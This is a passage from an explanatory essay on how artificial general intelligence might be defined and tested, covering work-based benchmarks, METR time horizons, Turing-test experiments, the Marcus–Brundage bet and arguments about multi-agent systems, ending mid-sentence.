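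In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the "Turing-AGI Test", a practical test of whether AI can do the work people are paid for. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work, which might begin with training as a call center operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

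The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance because, Ng argues, developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they can see, and a fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. The training period means that the test also measures learning, which most benchmarks of office work don't.

Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and a system wouldn't establish that by succeeding for one week in a call center. The proposal doesn't specify how many judges, jobs or repetitions the test requires. Ng hopes mainly to deflate hype, and a single clear failure would help do that. To support a claim of AGI, the organizers would have to draw many jobs at random from a published list and state the required pass rate in advance.

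### Benchmarks built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

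When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Scoring 50% on this measure is slightly easier than equalling the expert, because ties count in the model's favour. A model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50% scores 50%, although it loses more often than it wins. This hardly matters at a score of 83%. It matters more that each loss counts the same, whether the model chose an ugly font or invented a drug dose. The tasks also come with full instructions and all the necessary files, whereas people at work often have to find out what the client wants.

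The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval, with very different results. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. This result came almost a year before GPT-6 Astra, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

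In the autumn of 2025, models came close to parity with professionals on one collection of real professional work and failed almost completely on another, which consisted of freelance projects. The freelance projects were longer on average, and many needed video, 3D models or other files that the agents handled badly. A report that AI "matches professionals" therefore means little unless it also describes the work tested.

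GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. The scores show rapid progress between models, but OpenAI gave no human score for comparison.

By November OpenAI was using newer versions of two of these tests, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Its launch charts for GPT-6.2 included AutomationBench 1.0.6 and an internal second version of GDPval. Scores from different versions may not be comparable, and outsiders can't check a test that only OpenAI has.

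### How METR fits a time horizon

Percentages on different sets of tasks are hard to compare, so METR's time horizon uses hours of human work as a common unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model runs, and METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

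METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then attempts each task six times. The researchers plot its successes against the human times and fit a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve amounts to a simple rule:

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^k

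Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance of success, and odds of 4 mean 80%. The exponent k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Huxiu listed horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% under GPT-6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reads the values from METR's data file, confirms that these horizons belong to Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 has horizons of about 5.9 hours at 50% and 66 minutes at 80%.

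Putting these numbers into the rule gives k ≈ 0.59 for Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for GPT-5.2, and the following chances of success.

| Human time for the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 81% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 64% |
| 6 hours | 60% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 36% |

Opus 4.6 has twice the other model's 50% horizon, but the two are equally reliable on one-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length cuts Opus 4.6's odds of success by only about a third. Its odds are 1 to 1 (50%) on 12-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on 70-minute tasks, a difference in length of more than three doublings.

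The curve is shallow because human time is only a rough guide to what a model finds hard. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its 50% horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. But an employer who learned which tasks the model always completes could rely on it for work well beyond its 80% horizon.

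### How firm the measurements are

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The new set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%, although neither model had changed. For models since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

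The method of calculation also affects the estimates. METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake in March, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. On its data page, last updated in May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may not always raise its difficulty by the same amount either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 26 AI systems' results on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a reason for caution in interpreting a straight line on METR's chart.

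METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

In the same update, METR tested work that a program can't grade. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

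### Horizons on real jobs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own researchers' work. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

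A success rate of 46% at two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's times are for capable people who are new to a project, like new contractors, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam reports estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. At ten times the speed, a specialist could do a contractor's work week in half a day, which would explain most of the difference.

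It wouldn't explain the gap at higher reliability. Naam calculates that, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By Naam's estimate, the corresponding benchmark-based projections are 41 and 33 times higher. The projections convert general capability scores into task lengths, which may account for some of the excess. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it.

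A test outside the AI companies supports the same conclusion. In November, Hong tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### How the wording moves forecasts

Small differences in how people describe work can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median forecast, which Aguilera Briones cites, was that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. For the full automation of all occupations, the median was 2116.

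The 69-year gap is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Respondents were also told to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it, so law and custom shouldn't account for the difference. A more likely explanation is that people think of something short and well defined when they read "task", but of everything a surgeon or a primary school teacher does in a year when they read "occupation". Whatever the cause, at least one of the medians is a poor guide to what the researchers would conclude if they considered both questions together.

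The medians also move quickly. A year earlier, the same questions had produced 2060 and 2164.

Some newer surveys collect forecasts of quantities that statisticians can later check. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median member of its expert panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. Assisting with an hour of work is very different from replacing the worker, so this isn't a forecast of AGI.

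### AGI in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

For several years a great deal of money depended on the definition. OpenAI's page on its corporate structure stated that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI as defined in its Charter, and that Microsoft's licenses covered only technology from before that point. According to Huxiu, the contract never defined AGI. The 2023 investment round added a second, financial trigger, under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's systems could generate profits of around $100 billion.

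Profit is a poor measure of general ability, although an accountant can check a profit figure and no one can check whether a system does "most economically valuable work". A company could earn $100 billion from one narrow product if it had no competitors, and a system that could do every job might earn little if rivals sold equally good systems at cost.

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would still depend on the panel's decision. The panel meant that OpenAI would no longer judge its own claim, but the announcement didn't specify a test for the experts to apply.

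In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. In April, according to Huxiu, they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates, so the license runs to 2032 and the revenue share to 2030 whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. When a reporter asked Greg Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the word no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

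### Law, price and demand

Whether a machine is used for a job depends on more than its ability to do the work. If the law requires a licensed pharmacist to approve prescriptions, pharmacists will keep that work even if a system makes fewer mistakes than they do.

Price matters as well. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement, and below it the AI is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial that used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. An employer with a budget above $3,300 would have hired a person, even though the better models could do some of the work.

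Costs can also change while the model stays the same. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment with robot arms in which better control software cut the average AI processing cost of standing three bottles upright from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. The success rate rose from five attempts in ten to all ten.

Demand can make employment figures understate or overstate automation. Huxiu mentions a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI intensively were more likely to be adding staff. It also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen 19% below expectations. Neither finding measures how much of the work AI could do.

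These examples are a good reason not to use employment as the test. They are a much weaker objection to a definition based on the *ability* to do paid work, like the Charter's. But testing ability loses some of the advantages of using work as a standard, because a paid grader in an experiment has less at stake than a client who has to use the result. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are reasonable compromises, and would be better if their scores were always reported with the cost of the AI's work.

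### A list of jobs that keeps changing

Once a machine can do a task cheaply, people stop paying much for it, so the task makes up a smaller share of the economy. In the economy of 100 workers, the system did 62% of the work, measured by pay. If competition from AI then cuts pay for computer work by four-fifths, that work's share of total pay falls from 62% to about 25%. The system would no longer do "most economically valuable work", although it could still do everything it did before.

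A definition can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and their weights in a base year, as statisticians do with the basket of goods in some price indexes. The result then depends heavily on the year chosen. If the base year were 1800, when most American workers farmed, tractors and combine harvesters could do a large part of the listed work, though nobody would call them general intelligences. A recent base year avoids this problem for now. Adding Nilsson's requirement that one system learn all the jobs would exclude these machines whatever the base year.

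Even a good basket of tasks includes only paid work, so it counts childcare by a nanny but not by a parent, though both require the same abilities.

### Physical work

Nilsson's test and the Charter cover physical jobs on a plain reading. Ng's test, GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, AutomationBench and METR's time horizon cover only work done on a computer, so a perfect score on all five would not show that a system could do the work of a cook, nurse or electrician.

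In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher task they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. The models consistently struggled with grasping, and better hands or control software might fix some of this without a more intelligent model.

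A definition of general intelligence can fairly leave out physical work because a person who is paralyzed can be as intelligent as anyone, but that reason doesn't apply to a claim about most economically valuable work. A company that tests its AI system only on computer work can claim that the system outperforms people at "most work that people can do remotely". To claim more, it would need results from places like kitchens, hospitals and building sites.

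## Passing a telling test: conversation, practical tasks and discovery

Some definitions replace lists of jobs or mental abilities with one or a few feats meant to require general ability. This is practical because nobody has to agree on ten cognitive domains or decide how to weigh plumbing against accountancy. But passing is evidence of general ability only if no narrow system could pass too, and a pass alone can't establish that.

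### Turing's game

In Turing's 1950 proposal, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and must decide which is the person. Conversation seemed a good choice because it can cover any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem. The sample answer to the sum is wrong by 100, and Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

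Turing also predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He offered this only as a forecast, though people often treat it as a pass mark.

The strongest case that a machine has passed the Turing test comes from trials that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego first reported in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. Each judge chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which one was human (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). The main experiments had 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online survey platform, and conversations lasted five minutes. A replication with 205 new participants used 15-minute conversations.

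Some models got only basic instructions, in which they were told that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others got a persona prompt to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

| System | Instructions | Minutes | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 5 | 38% |
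| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | None | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | None | 15 | 17% |

A perfect imitation of a person would be judged human 50% of the time, because the judge could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so it was distinguishable from people, and a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The judges noticed a difference but were wrong about which side was human. LLaMa's 56% was statistically no different from chance, which makes it the better imitation in the literal sense.

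Judges took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human in nearly a quarter of its five-minute games, which is a reason to doubt their judgment. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, disputed whether fooling average judges for five minutes should count as a pass. The 15-minute replication partly addresses this dispute, since judges got better at spotting ELIZA but still couldn't reliably spot the language models.

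### Who wrote the persona

GPT-4.5's success rate fell by half without the persona prompt, so it is unclear how much credit belongs to the researchers who wrote the prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a Finnish experiment that tested this with a newer model. The researchers described the experiment to a language model and asked it to write the prompt. The model wrote a page of advice on how to seem ordinary, such as forgetting details, hesitating and avoiding lists. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, then gave the prompt to ChatGPT 5.2.

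They expected the model to fail because Finnish makes up little of the text that models train on, everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language, and many Finns are used to AI. But in 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

The researchers decided in advance to count the result as a pass if it did not differ significantly from chance. That rule is lenient for so few games, because the figures are also compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time over many more games. Still, the result weakens the objection that models pass only because a person scripts their role.

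It also shows that colloquial Finnish often misled the judges. In 23 rounds a judge took it as a sign of a human author. Fifteen of those judgments were wrong, two were correct, and the judges marked the other six as uncertain.

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, and each participant judged whether the others were human or machine. Participants sometimes mistook models for people, but some differences remained noticeable despite the models' polished language.

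### What the passes measured

Jones and Bergen caution that their results don't show human intelligence or consciousness. The judges mostly made small talk, and they tended to choose as the human the participant who made typing errors, lacked some piece of knowledge or answered informally. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

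A machine that shows everything it can do therefore fails. It has to feign ignorance convincingly to pass. Turing anticipated that machines would make deliberate mistakes, but he did so when a judge could still expose a machine by asking for something difficult, which is no longer the case.

Segersven and Henttonen argue that the game tests whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social group. In an earlier version with rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. They add that the outcome depends on how well the judges understand AI. If Finns learned that models write good slang, the same model might fail a later test, so a pass is not a fixed property of the model.

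Some academics draw bolder conclusions about current AI. Johnson reports that four other UC San Diego researchers were debating whether AGI had arrived when the 73% result came out, and later published a comment in *Nature*. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus treat that comment as a claim that AGI already exists, and reply that success on individual tasks, however impressive, is not enough to show general intelligence.

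### Making coffee, earning a degree, founding a company

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that a machine can't pass by conversation alone. A robot must enter an ordinary home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee, which requires finding the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, and working out which buttons to press. Ben Goertzel proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot enrolls at a university, takes the same classes as other students and earns a degree. The AGI Society lists both among the tests covered by a survey at a 2020 AGI conference.

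In November 2026, the language models in Artificial Analysis's humanoid simulation could hardly load a dishwasher. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen requires similar grasping, and the robot must also find everything it needs. A robot trained specifically for kitchens might do much better, but the coffee test was meant to rule out such narrow solutions. Wozniak's test would need to specify what training is allowed and how many homes to use before anyone could call a result a pass.

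The college test has a different loophole. A language model that read the textbooks during training can pass many exams without learning anything in class. To test learning, the university would have to teach material that was new to the model, and the robot would have to retain it from one term to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories, so it would have struggled to retain the material, whatever its exam results.

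Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, defined AGI in March 2026 as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In September he announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, without mentioning such a company. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that this ability remains hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent alone, builds a business of that size. Even then, investors' enthusiasm could account for much of the valuation.

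### The lesson of chess

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. This was a reasonable guess, because people who play chess well plan ahead, learn from their defeats and judge positions they have never seen, and can use those abilities elsewhere.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at chess. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules its engineers had tuned with the help of strong players. None of this helped it hold a conversation or even play checkers. The prediction that a machine could play great chess came true without the general ability that had been assumed necessary.

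The mistake was to assume that anything that does a task must do it the way people do, and it can recur with any task. A Turing test judge makes a similar inference when they take a typing error as a sign of a person in a hurry, since a model can be prompted to make such errors.

Defenders of this kind of test reply that the tasks should be varied and that one system should have to do all of them. Fast search wins at chess, for example, but doesn't help a system follow a film. A developer could still combine ten narrow solutions to ten tasks and present them as one system, so this reply depends on how strictly the judges enforce the one-system rule.

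### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

The best-known list of this kind comes from a bet between Gary Marcus, an AI skeptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published it on December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do eight of the ten listed tasks by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. Both agree that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

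They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. In the order of their list, the tasks are:

- Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives.
- Do the same for a new novel.
- Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything.
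- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
- Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases.
- Produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and nonfiction.
- Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar.
- Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
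- Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in hardware.

A panel that both men accept will judge the results. Developers can't divide the work among ten completely separate systems, but they may use modest resources to tailor a system to each task. The suggested amount is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. That is generous, since ten person-weeks could be enough to build a harness as specialized as the hand-crafted one that failed on an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game. The panel will probably need to consider how general the successful systems are, which the bet allows.

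Any count of the tasks Astra has met is an opinion until the panel rules. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned news summary, attributes to Marcus the view that Astra meets one or two of the ten, but doesn't name which. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by this list "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". As an example, he said the older GPT-5.6 took three hours under his supervision to move playlists between two music services. His complaint about reliability is fair, but moving playlists is not one of the ten tasks.

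Converting proofs is probably the task closest to being passed. According to AGI Society, OpenAI used Astra to formalize and verify the Navier–Stokes proof that a stronger internal model had found. But after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, Marcus and Brundage set the bet's standard at 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. They restricted the task to proofs that build on what existing formal libraries contain or nearly contain.

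The evidence on video games is mixed. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can learn unfamiliar puzzle games and solve them efficiently, but those games are much smaller than most commercial ones. In July 2026, two months before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test built on a complex board game and reported that AI struggled to improve with experience. The ability to write legal briefs has been tested only indirectly. GDPval includes legal briefs, but its graders choose the better piece of work, so a brief with a false citation could still win.

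For the creative tasks, judges would also have to establish how much a person contributed. Some visual novels on the game store Steam are advertised as almost entirely AI-made. *Hurtling through 2026*, which scores a set of AI forecasts, suggests that most of these games probably took more human work than a single short prompt.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks call for superintelligence rather than AGI. The arithmetic supports this, since a system that does all six ordinary and expert tasks still needs two of the last four to pass. Even if it converts the proofs, it must also write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a Nobel-level discovery, which hardly any well-educated adults could do.

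The list is therefore much more useful for confirming AGI than for ruling it out. Eight passes by one system would be hard to explain without general ability, but a system that passed six could still be as capable as most people. Marcus had earlier predicted, under a stricter rule than the bet's, that no *single* system would solve more than four by the end of 2025 (*2025 in AI predictions*).

### The Metaculus question

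Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks when developers will announce the first general AI system. Its answer needs criteria that strangers can apply years later, so it spells out more than the bet does. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, requires "a single unified software system" and sets only tasks that at least some people can complete. There are four requirements:

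1. Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose a machine.
2. Assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people.
3. Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic fields.
4. Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

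The system must also be integrated enough to explain its exam answers or describe its progress while it builds the car. This requirement is stricter than a ban on ten separate systems, because a bundle of specialist programs would have trouble reporting on one another's work.

Leading models reached the 90% exam average before 2026, and current models can probably solve the programming problems too, but neither result would count unless the same system met every requirement. The published Turing tests do not meet the first requirement. Jones and Bergen's tests lasted no more than 15 minutes. Some Finnish games ran for more than an hour, but they used only text, and the judges had little instruction on how to identify a machine. The model car task looks hardest, given how badly language models grasp plates in a simulation.

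Longterm Wiki's copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows that on March 15, 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put the date at September 2032. Because one system has to pass all four tests, their forecast may depend as much on progress in robot hands as on progress in reasoning.

The question may be too easy in another respect. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities on its own, might still qualify. Traders gave a 76% chance that the creator would not consider the winning system AGI. That figure is weak evidence because the market used play money and had few participants, but the worry is sound because all four tasks are public and a developer could prepare a system for each of them.

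### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis proposes a test that a system could not pass by studying examples, because its training data would predate the answer. Developers would train the system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* dates the remark to February 17, 2026, in Bangalore.

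In an earlier interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said that AI could play Go at the level of a world champion and asked whether it could have *invented* Go. He contrasted proving existing conjectures with coming up with new ones.

In the same interview he said that AGI should be consistent across all cognitive tasks. A system that discovered general relativity but failed at simple sums would pass the test without meeting this definition. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to discover the theory, so failing the test would not show whether a system has ordinary human abilities.

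The test is also hard to run because there is little text to train on. Researchers at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of historical models with cut-off years that include 1913, and trained them from scratch on about 80 billion tokens. Leading models train on many trillions. Ranke-4B is useful for studying how people of the period wrote, but it has only four billion parameters. If it failed to find general relativity, we would learn little about what a much larger model could do with the same text.

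Later knowledge can also leak into the test. A scanned book from 1905 may have a preface from 1950 or the wrong date in its catalog entry. Teaching a model to answer questions usually takes modern examples. The people who run the test also know the answer, and they supply much of the theory if they ask whether space might be curved or pick the one promising reply out of 10,000.

The exact cut-off also matters. Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. In June 1911 he submitted a paper calculating how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and got about half the value that the finished theory gives. A system trained on everything up to December would therefore start with part of Einstein's own solution. The attempt could still be graded fairly, because a correct theory has to double that value and account for a small discrepancy in Mercury's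 orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

Finally, the test uses a single discovery that is known in advance, so a developer could build a program that searches for equations of the right mathematical type, much as Deep Blue searched for moves. Testers could guard against this by using several discoveries from different sciences, each with its own cut-off, and keeping the choice secret until the system is finished.

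An open problem would avoid leaks, since nobody has written the answer down. A computer can check a new proof, but testing a new theory of nature requires observations, which can take years. Astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight predicted by general relativity until 1919, four years after Einstein completed the theory.

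## Whether general ability requires many agents: the arguments

Most definitions of AGI describe what "a system" must do without specifying whether the system can be a group. The Metaculus question requires "a single unified software system", while OpenAI's Charter uses the plural "systems". The difference matters because some AI products already run as *multi-agent systems*, in which several model-driven agents divide a task and exchange messages. In a *single-agent system*, one model works through a task in a single sequence of decisions, with or without tools.

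### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Researchers who connect AGI with groups of agents may be making any of four claims:

- Coordination among agents is necessary for AGI. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, argue this from learning theory, and Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, make a similar claim from the philosophy of science.
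- AGI will probably appear first in a group. This is the view of Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*. *Holos* (2026) also considers many limited agents working together a more plausible route to AGI than one ever-larger model.
- A group can count as AGI even if none of its members would. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes general intelligence as something that a coordinated pool of AI services could provide.
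- Coordinating with others is an ability that AGI must have. Bullard, in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, calls cooperation critical for AGI, and Google DeepMind's cognitive profile includes social cognition.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. For example, four people can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, and groups probably moved pianos before any machine could. But a single crane can also move a piano, so a group is not necessary. Whether an agent works well with others is a separate question, because an agent could have that skill and still do most of its work alone.

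### The average trap

Liao and colleagues call agentic AI, meaning coordinated groups of specialized agents, "a necessary paradigm" in their abstract, though they describe it only as a "foreseeable pathway" in their title. Their first argument, which they call the average trap, is that a single model trained on many different tasks has to settle on one set of parameters. If the tasks conflict, the compromise is worse for each task than a specialist's parameters.

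Suppose a model has just one parameter, θ. The first task goes best at θ = 2 and the second at θ = 6, and the error on each is the squared distance from its best value. If the tasks are equally common, the best compromise is θ = 4, with an error of 4 on both. Two specialists would have no error at all. If mistakes on the first task cost three times as much, the best compromise moves to θ = 3, and the squared distance on the second task rises from 4 to 9. For a model with one parameter, the general formula for the penalty is:

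penalty = Σ ½ × αₖ × Hₖ × (θ − θₖ)²

Here αₖ is how common task k is, θₖ is its best parameter value, and Hₖ is how steeply its error rises as the parameter moves away from that value.

The toy model cannot fit both tasks because it has to use the same θ for each. A real model receives the task as part of its input, so it can learn to treat a French sentence differently from a sum, just as a two-line program could set θ to 2 for the first task and 6 for the second. Liao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each task has its own best parameters and that these differ. But they next assume a model large enough to fit every training example, and such a model would have no conflict between tasks left on its training data.

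Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks don't satisfy their proof's assumption, but maintain that the conclusion holds whenever tasks push the parameters in conflicting directions. Such conflicts occur and can slow training, but they don't have to leave a permanent penalty. They also calculate that the penalty shrinks in proportion to how much structure the tasks share, so tasks that share 80% of their structure would have a fifth of the full penalty. The overlap among human tasks may be large. Writing a contract and writing an apology, for example, both depend on grammar, knowledge of the world and guessing how the reader will react.

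Even if the penalty is real, it doesn't rule out a single model being AGI. The penalty is the gap between a generalist and the best specialist, while most definitions of AGI compare the system with people. A model could translate slightly worse than the best translation program and still translate better than nearly everyone. Liao and colleagues avoid this objection only by requiring AGI to perform optimally on a nearly infinite range of human tasks, which is far stricter than any definition described so far.

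### The claimed advantage in learning from data

The second part of the argument is about how quickly errors fall as training data grows. An input can take many numbers to describe even when the task depends on only a few. A photograph of a turning head contains thousands of pixel values, but if only the head's angle changes, that one number determines them all. Liao and colleagues write D for the number of dimensions of the whole input space and d for the much smaller number that matters within one task.

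A model learning from N examples in the whole space has an error of about N^(−1/D), because examples spread thinly when there are many dimensions. If K agents each learn one task from an equal share of the data, each has an error of about (N/K)^(−1/d). Liao and colleagues conclude that the agents' total error divided by the single model's is:

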